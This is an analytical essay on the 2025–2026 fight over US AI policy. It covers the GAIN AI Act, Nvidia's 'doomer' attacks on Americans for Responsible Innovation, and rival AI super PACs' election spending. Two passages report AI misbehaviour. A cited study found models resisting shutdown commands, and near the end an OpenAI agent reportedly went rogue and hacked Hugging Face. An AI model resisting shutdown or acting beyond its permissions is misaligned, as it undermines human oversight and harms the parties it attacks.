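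This would have given American buyers first choice, and Nvidia could still have sold China whatever they did not want. The first version of the GAIN AI Act seems to have been stricter. Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much* quoted a passage that made it American policy to deny export licenses for the most powerful chips, and Tom's Hardware read the text as covering sales to allies too.

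Carson and Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative policy group, wrote to the Senate on 9 September in support of the act. In their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published, they said that the act placed no restrictions on allies. Their main argument was that each chip Nvidia makes for China uses capacity that could have served an American buyer. These weaker chips need the same memory and packaging lines, where factories join memory and processor, as Nvidia's newest chips, which in late 2024 were booked about 12 months ahead. The letter quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as telling investors that "Everything's sold out." It added that if there was no shortage, Nvidia could fill every American order and then export freely, so the act would cost it nothing.

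Huang's remark is weaker evidence than it looks. Transformer quotes him as saying "The buzz is, everything is sold out", which sounds more like a report of market talk, and Nvidia later said that it had been distinguishing chip sales from cloud rentals. The dilemma is also incomplete. Brookings objected that even without a shortage, a Chinese buyer would know that an American could take over the deal at the last minute, and would offer less. Foreign chipmakers would also learn about Nvidia's pending sales from the public notices. The term "backlog" was so vague that regulators could punish a company for a shortage that nobody had foreseen.

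In *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell called the act protectionism because it covered older chips that Chinese customers were otherwise free to buy. He thought that licensing paperwork would delay deliveries to all customers, including Americans, and that lost sales abroad would leave Nvidia less money for research. He also denied that there was a chip shortage, citing Nvidia and a White House official. Gregory Allen, also at CSIS, disputed this in Transformer, saying that Nvidia had always had more willing customers than chips since 2022, so any chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for another customer.

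Allen's point explains more of the evidence from September, but it did not settle the matter. Brookings pointed out that by late October, executives at Amazon and Microsoft were telling investors that electricity was a bigger constraint than chips. A company that lacks the power to run more chips loses little when those chips are sold to China.

Brookings disclosed that Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors. But according to ARI, Microsoft's policy chief had called the revised act "really positive", so Brookings was arguing against a bill that one of its donors liked. The network's critics rarely consider that groups funded by Open Philanthropy might also disagree with their donor.

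### Nvidia's campaign against "doomers"

Nvidia's lobbying went beyond economic arguments. On 9 September, the date of ARI's letter, The New York Times (2025) published a report on it by Tripp Mickle and Cade Metz. According to TheFly, the report described a "lobbying blitz" that cast the Republican-sponsored rules as left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers".

Nvidia's best-known phrase, "doomer science fiction", described the AI Diffusion Rule in the statement Gizmodo quoted, though many retellings apply it more broadly. The rule was a Biden-era plan to limit chip exports to most of the world, and the Trump administration rescinded it before companies had to comply. Nvidia argued that the GAIN AI Act would "solve a problem that does not exist" and accused unnamed "pundits", who may well have included ARI, of feeding Congress "fake news" about chip supply. By comparing the bill to the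 Diffusion Rule, Nvidia attached the word "doomer" to it, although the bill's supporters were talking about waiting lists for chips.

The same Gizmodo article called ARI "a lobbying group for the AI industry". This was wrong, and Gizmodo also had to correct the article's statement that Nvidia was based in China. But the mistake about ARI is understandable, because Carson had called chips the "jet engine" of the American AI industry and said that keeping them at home would speed up American research. A reader who knew nothing else about ARI would be unlikely to take it for a doomer group.

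People who fear AI catastrophe may also favor export controls, as Landau-Taylor noted, and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm also defended the act. Support for the act is therefore weak evidence of anyone's beliefs. But it is some evidence against the idea that ARI wanted to deprive the industry of computing power, since the act would have sent more chips to the American companies with the most advanced models.

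The act passed the Senate on 9 October as part of the defense bill, but the House version had no equivalent. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, pressed lawmakers to cut it. On 3 December, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang courts Washington amid China chip export debate* (Combs, 2025) reported that Huang was in the capital lobbying Congress and the administration. He met Trump the same day. Lawmakers dropped the act from the defense bill that week, which Huang called "wise", according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. The timing suggests that his lobbying helped defeat the act, but it might have failed anyway because Sacks opposed it and the House bill didn't include it. The administration later cleared exports of a stronger chip, the H200, but China kept Nvidia out. The Wire China quotes Allen as saying that Nvidia had "really damaged their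 credibility on Capitol Hill".

### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November Sacks extended the accusation from lobbyists to public opinion. The Fortune article *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion from effective altruist billionaires. He cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States, and attributed the gap to "propaganda money." The article does not mention ARI, though Sacks's description would cover any advocacy group that Moskovitz funded.

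The $1 billion figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps organizations concerned with AI risk. She counted what Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried had given to efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. Her total therefore includes research into making models safer, and it does not show how much was spent on persuading voters to dislike AI. The two known grants to ARI and its sister charity would come to about 0.6 percent of the total.

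The poll is no better as evidence, because China and the United States differ in far more than how much Moskovitz spends in each. Carson used much the same comparison on The Chuck Toddcast to argue that Americans dislike AI because they think a few rich people can hijack their political system. He has not tested this theory, which suits ARI as much as Sacks's untested theory suits the industry.

People's stated fears are better evidence of where the distrust came from. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the public worries about cheating, bias and lost jobs, "rather than existential risk". If a campaign about extinction had created the distrust, more people should be worried about extinction. Sacks could reply that the groups adapt their message to the audience, and ARI does campaign on children's safety and jobs. But these worries also have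 obvious sources outside any campaign. Woolf describes parents who blame a chatbot for their son's suicide, and Christians who object to creating a mind that might supersede humans. Carson, who lives in Oklahoma, reports a "data center rebellion" among his Trump-voting neighbors. Advocacy may have added to the distrust, but nobody has shown how much, and there would probably be plenty of distrust without ARI.

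The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was still citing Sacks's charge in April, but some of the industry's allies reject it. In September, Robby Soave warned the pro-AI side against "paranoia and bad faith" in *AI doom is misguided, not a psyop* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason.

### What Carson says he believes

No known statement by Carson or ARI rejects the word "doomer" outright, although one may exist. The closest is an indirect response in an interview that The Chuck Toddcast published on 19 March 2026. Asked who paid for ARI, Carson named some funders, said that AI could be powerful and transformative, and added that "we don't want to kill the golden goose either". He later argued that Congress should not shield AI companies from lawsuits as it had shielded social media, but said that this was "not to say AI should be prohibited". ARI's answer in 2025 was even less direct.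 In a letter with American Compass, it described the GAIN AI Act as "America First" and "pro-innovation", which sounds like a reply to Nvidia but does not mention the label.

Carson has been more open about his own beliefs. In Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI*, he called himself a "super user" of language models for research and coding. He also listed present harms, including algorithmic bias, dangers to children, and students letting chatbots think for them. He worried, too, that people might lose control of a "misaligned" AI, one whose goals differ from theirs.

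He thinks the two kinds of harm are linked, because a society needs working institutions to deal with a dangerous AI. If algorithms divide voters and chatbots weaken people's ability to think, Congress will be less able to act when it has to. He made much the same argument in his May 2025 talk, months before Sacks's post, so he did not invent it to escape the label. The argument is plausible, but he has offered little evidence that present AI damages institutions enough to matter later.

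In that talk Carson also complained that policymakers fixate on chatbots and neglect the more mundane systems used to decide who gets credit or whom the police watch. Raji had made a similar complaint in 2023, that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from present harms. Carson even questioned one of the standard catastrophe scenarios, suggesting that terrorists have good reasons to prefer explosives. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had a billion dollars and skilled scientists, yet its nerve gas killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway, while the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $500,000.

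By March 2026 he sounded more worried. He told The Chuck Toddcast that most leading models already surpassed PhD virologists in knowledge, and that the law should forbid companies from releasing any model that could develop a bioweapon. This is compatible with his earlier position, since a rare attack may still be worth preventing.

### Three meanings of "doomer"

In September 2026, Barack Obama wrote that he was not "a doomer who thinks it [AI] will inevitably lead to humanity's destruction", according to Gil (2026) in *Barack Obama*. This is the strictest sense of the word, and Carson is not a doomer in that sense either. He told Coruzant Technologies that AI would bring "extraordinary danger" and that some paths were "quite dystopian", but that others led to a healthier, wealthier and better-educated world. Under a looser definition, a doomer is someone who thinks extinction is fairly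 likely, but no estimate from Carson has surfaced.

Other people use "doomer" for anyone who wants AI development halted. Pause AI, which is on Landau-Taylor's list, fits that description, but ARI does not. ARI asked the Senate to give American AI companies priority access to chips, which a group that wanted a halt would not have done. The rule on bioweapons would come closest to a halt, but it would apply to the release of particular models, and companies could keep developing them.

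ARI counts as a doomer group if the term covers anyone who sees catastrophe as one of several reasons to regulate AI. Carson has spoken about loss of control, and ARI publicized a finding by Palisade Research, another group on Landau-Taylor's list, that some models resisted shutdown commands in up to 97 percent of cases. Open Philanthropy filed its grant to ARI under risks from advanced AI, so funder and grantee share this concern. But this definition would also make Obama a doomer, since he named catastrophe as a possible outcome and welcomed the AI companies' agreement to slow down. Landau-Taylor defined doomers as people who expect extinction, but he listed ARI, which fits only the loosest meaning of the word.

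## Election money and the wider accusations, 2026

Carson left his job as president of the University of Tulsa in May 2025 to run ARI and its sister charity full time. Later that year he and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First Action, which tries to influence elections as well as policy. Roll Call reported that they planned a super PAC for each party and hoped to raise $50 million to offset "anti-safeguard super PACs". Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The two planned super PACs would back candidates who opposed selling America's best chips to China and wanted "reasonable guardrails" on AI.

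Carson leads the Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, and Stewart leads the Republican one, Defending Our Values, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, part of a campaign finance tracker. A third super PAC, Public First, mostly passes money to the other two. The parent of all three, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4), like ARI.

### Anthropic's $40 million

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action. On 21 July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million and specified that the group could not use either gift to influence any candidate's election.

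ARI's rule against corporate money would have forced it to refuse both gifts, but the rule does not cover Public First Action. No known record shows any of Anthropic's money reaching ARI. But Carson leads both groups, and they share much of a platform. Anthropic wanted Public First Action to promote transparency about the most powerful models, export controls on chips, and rules on AI-enabled bioweapons and cyberattacks, and to oppose preemption unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. ARI already held its positions on chips and preemption in 2025, before the first gift. Even so, Carson is president of a group that refuses AI companies' money and now runs another that depends on it. Anthropic's first gift was a quarter of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

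The ban on using Anthropic's gifts for elections matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for polling and public education, Public First Action can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. By 30 September it had moved about $24 million to its super PACs, according to the filings in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, *Defending Our Values PAC* and *Public First*. Anthropic's terms required all of this to come from other donors, whom Public First Action does not name. A super PAC must disclose its donors, but when a donor is a 501(c)(4), the public sees only that group's name.

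Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticized the arrangement when the sum was still $5.5 million. It called it ironic that a group whose top policy issue was transparency was hiding its own donors, and noted that Leading the Future, the group's main opponent, disclosed the donors to its super PACs. Public First Action declined to comment on its donors. Carson runs both ARI, which voluntarily names its main supporters, and Public First Action, which keeps most of its own secret. Outsiders cannot check whether Coefficient Giving or ARI's other donors also fund Public First Action.

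Carson does not appear to have replied in detail to the charge that all this helps Anthropic. The closest thing to a reply is a remark in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had also given. The filings show some of these donations, but Anthropic's staff gave the Public First super PAC far more, about $3.15 million, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. One DeepMind employee gave it $250,000 and one OpenAI employee $5,000. Anthropic says the policies it supports would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself, a claim that depends on the policies and not on who paid to promote them.

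### Leading the Future and Build American AI

Leading the Future, which is older and richer, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. It also has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts the super PACs' receipts at $80.8 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. These four people supplied more than 90 percent of the receipts.

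The network has announced much larger totals than its filings show. It claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in its filings. By April it claimed more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The difference may be pledges, or money given to its nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors. Public First Action's $80 million is also hard to check.

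Josh Vlasto, who runs Leading the Future with the Republican consultant Zac Moffatt, told CNBC that the group wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" for AI and that Congress should act while the technology is young. The worry that 50 states will write 50 sets of rules is reasonable. Vlasto denied that the group opposes all state laws, citing its support for New York's RAISE Act, which regulates AI developers. But the group supported the act only after Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded lawmakers to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties, and it spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the assemblyman who had pushed for the stricter version. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress passed a comprehensive law. The two sides therefore disagree less about preemption itself than about what Congress should have to pass in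 exchange.

Build American AI promotes the same national framework to the public. Its director, Nathan Leamer, once worked at Targeted Victory, the consultancy Moffatt co-founded, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that a marketing agency working for the group had offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. Groups worried about extinction also pay for videos. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

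Obsolete, a newsletter hostile to the industry, reports a more serious allegation. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog, linked Build American AI to two X accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second posed as an opponent of AI and posted violent imagery. If the link is correct, someone on the industry's side was faking the extremism that the industry's allies blame on doomers.

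OpenAI has repeatedly denied any connection with Leading the Future, and Brockman says he donated in a personal capacity. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped set the group up but says he is not involved in its day-to-day work. But Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist quoted in Obsolete, said congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. Anthropic's relationship with Public First Action, by contrast, is openly corporate.

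### What the election money bought

The two networks opposed each other directly in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, where Bores was a candidate. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) put the AI money in the race at $27 million, including money from other super PACs that supported Bores. On election night, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

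The spending totals in the table come from Transformer's and Citation Needed's trackers and run to early December 2026. The fundraising figures come from the groups' own announcements.

| | Public First network | Leading the Future network |
|---|---|---|
| Announced fundraising | $80 million by June 2026 | More than $140 million by April 2026 |
| Super PAC spending on candidates | $26.4 million | $37.6 million |
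| Spending on Bores | $15.0 million for him | $8.2 million against him |
| Bores's share of the total | 57% | 22% |

Carson had told CNBC that his side would spend in 50 to 60 races. Transformer's trackers show it spending for or against 16 candidates. By the end of June, every candidate his side had backed except Bores had won a primary, and so had 25 of the 28 whom Leading the Future supported. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) found that most of the contests in which AI and cryptocurrency groups spent were never really in doubt. These records are therefore less impressive than they sound, since backing a sure winner may earn some gratitude but does not change who sits in Congress.

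Both networks lost races in November. Leading the Future spent about $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews. Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First's network had spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques, a Republican in Alabama, in his primary, but he then lost to the Democratic incumbent. The network did better in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against the Republican congressman Gabe Evans, who lost his seat to the Democrat Manny Rutinel (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). It had also supported Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska in his primary, and he kept his seat.

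Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future did get little for its money in competitive races, and Sam Altman had conceded in October that AI money in politics was not working. But Public First's own biggest bet also failed, and Democrats won control of Congress that night (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so Republicans could have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. Voters rejected data center projects in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which is better evidence of what the public wanted. Those votes show anger at buildings and electricity bills more than support for ARI's proposals.

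In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated a few days before the vote that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He suggested that the Bores primary had scared the industry away from public attention. If so, Public First's money had an effect, but the industry's unpopularity explains the retreat just as well.

### The Bull Moose Project's $43 billion

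In May 2026 the Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, published *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report on effective altruist donors and the people behind Anthropic. The figure in the title is the sum of $5.9 billion already spent and $37.8 billion pledged, so about 86 percent of it is money that donors have not yet given.

The $5.9 billion covers about six years. Coefficient Giving's grants make up $3.9 billion of it, apparently for all of its causes, since Semafor had counted only about $330 million for AI risk by October 2023. Grants for causes such as mosquito nets do not amount to a political operation. The two known grants to ARI and its sister charity total $6 million, which would be about 0.1 percent of the $5.9 billion. The summary names the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, but not ARI.

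Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their fortunes. The dollar value of the pledges depends on the price at which they sell their shares. The Bull Moose Project predicts that the money will be "politically aligned", but a pledge to give money away does not commit the founders to spending it on politics.

The figure for political giving is the least reliable. According to the summary, the donors gave more than $611 million, 99.8 percent of it to Democrats. Moskovitz accounts for $135 million, and the other named donors include Reid Hoffman, Reed Hastings and Sam Bankman-Fried. Hoffman and Hastings are wealthy Democrats who would give to the party even without any concern about AI. In *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence of Effective Altruists*, the group's president, Buzzetti, applied the same percentage only to donations from Anthropic's founders,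 board and employees. It is possible but unlikely that two different sets of donors both gave 99.8 percent to Democrats. The New York Post then described the $611 million as including gifts to dark money groups and AI safety organizations.

The report has better evidence about Moskovitz, who, by its count, gave nothing to Republicans. A Republican may reasonably ask why so partisan a donor funds ARI, a bipartisan group, but Moskovitz's political donations don't show that ARI itself is partisan.

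Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a critical blog post, examined who wrote the report. The Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute. Trump's former chief of staff oversees the institute, and Trump gave it $1 million. The blog post gives no evidence that AI companies paid for the report, but it shows that the Post quoted Leamer on "AI doomerism" without telling readers who funds Build American AI.

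### Hired Republicans and real ones

The Bull Moose Project also accused the movement of hiring about six lobbyists and firms with Republican ties as "cover", while its staff, donors and agenda remained Democratic. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) covered both this claim and the story of Humans First. That group grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, whose early funding came from Open Philanthropy, and at first it brought left and right together. A month after a joint meeting in New York, it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who had helped organize the rally of 6 January 2021. Some Trump allies suspected it was a front.

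Kremer replied that the group had separated from the center before she joined, that Moskovitz had not funded the center for several years, and that "we have not taken any money from him". She said that reports of chatbots manipulating children had led her to get involved. More than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, signed the group's letter asking Trump to require government approval of the most powerful models before release. Even if effective altruists built the organization, it is very unlikely that they hired everyone who signed.

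Public First's spending is some evidence against the charge, although a group that wanted Republican cover would also spend money on Republicans. Excluding spending on Bores, about 70 percent of its super PAC money went through the Republican arm. In July it announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). One reader of Transformer complained that Public First was funding "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety".

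Republicans' positions are more telling when they carry a political risk. The Bull Moose Project itself complained that the network was copying California's AI safety law in Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee, all of which had Republican governors. When the Trump administration moved against state bills to protect children online in Utah and Florida, Republican lawmakers objected, according to Rocco in the ARI press release *ARI President Brad Carson Details How White House AI Framework Fails Kids*. The donors may well be mostly Democrats, but the coalition includes Republicans who are willing to oppose a Republican president.

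### ARI's requests, and which of them would burden Anthropic

Carson (2026) set out ARI's case on liability and preemption to the Senate Commerce Committee on 18 March, in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*. The hearing was about Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. In 1997 a federal appeals court read it to protect even a company that knew about harmful content and left it up. Carson argued that a chatbot's answer is different from a user's post because the company trains and adjusts the model that writes the answer. He concluded that the law's text should not protect AI companies, but he wanted Congress to say so before a court decided otherwise, and he endorsed a bill by Senators Hawley and Durbin that would do this.

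He made a similar argument against preemption without federal rules. If Congress blocks the state laws that injured people sue under, he argued, judges will never get the cases they need to develop rules on AI, and by the time the harm is obvious the industry will be strong enough to keep its immunity. He said Congress should preempt state laws only in exchange for a real federal framework. It could include liability standards that agencies adjust to the level of risk, independent audits, and compulsory insurance that costs more for more capable systems.

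The White House promised in December 2025 that preemption would protect children, creators and communities, but Carson of ARI called the framework it released in March "an abdication of responsibility". In June ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, organized a letter in which more than 200 state lawmakers opposed preemption in a House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. ARI published its own governance framework on 10 August. In September more than two dozen groups from left and right asked the White House to release its voluntary framework on AI security, according to ARI's press page.

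Liability would burden Anthropic as much as anyone. Carson named its model, Claude, alongside ChatGPT as a product whose output Section 230 should not protect. Insurance priced by capability would fall hardest on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Anthropic requested neither measure in its two statements about the gifts, so ARI's support for them is the best evidence that it is not simply following Anthropic's requests. Anthropic could afford the premiums more easily than a start-up trying to catch up with it, which is a version of the regulatory capture argument. However, a start-up with a weak model would pay little.

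Audits are a weaker test of ARI's independence from Anthropic, because in July Anthropic itself called for independent evaluation, civil penalties and a government power to block dangerous models. Such rules would bind Anthropic, but they would be a heavier burden on a rival that does less testing now. Chip export controls would mostly hurt Nvidia and Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so ARI's position on them coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticizes the company, told The Washington Post that many people in AI safety risked being "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. The testimony on liability is a fair answer to that criticism, at least in ARI's case.

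On 30 July, Carson and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wrote to Trump asking him to investigate OpenAI, after an OpenAI agent had gone rogue and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They wanted independent auditors to help find out what had happened. This request looks the most convenient for Anthropic, which had announced its second $20 million for Carson's other organization nine days earlier. The hack is enough to explain the letter, and it would have been odd for ARI to ignore the hack after asking for incident reports since 2024. But ARI does not ask for an investigation of Anthropic in any of the 2026 letters on its press page, and doing so would do more to answer the suspicion than any donor rule.
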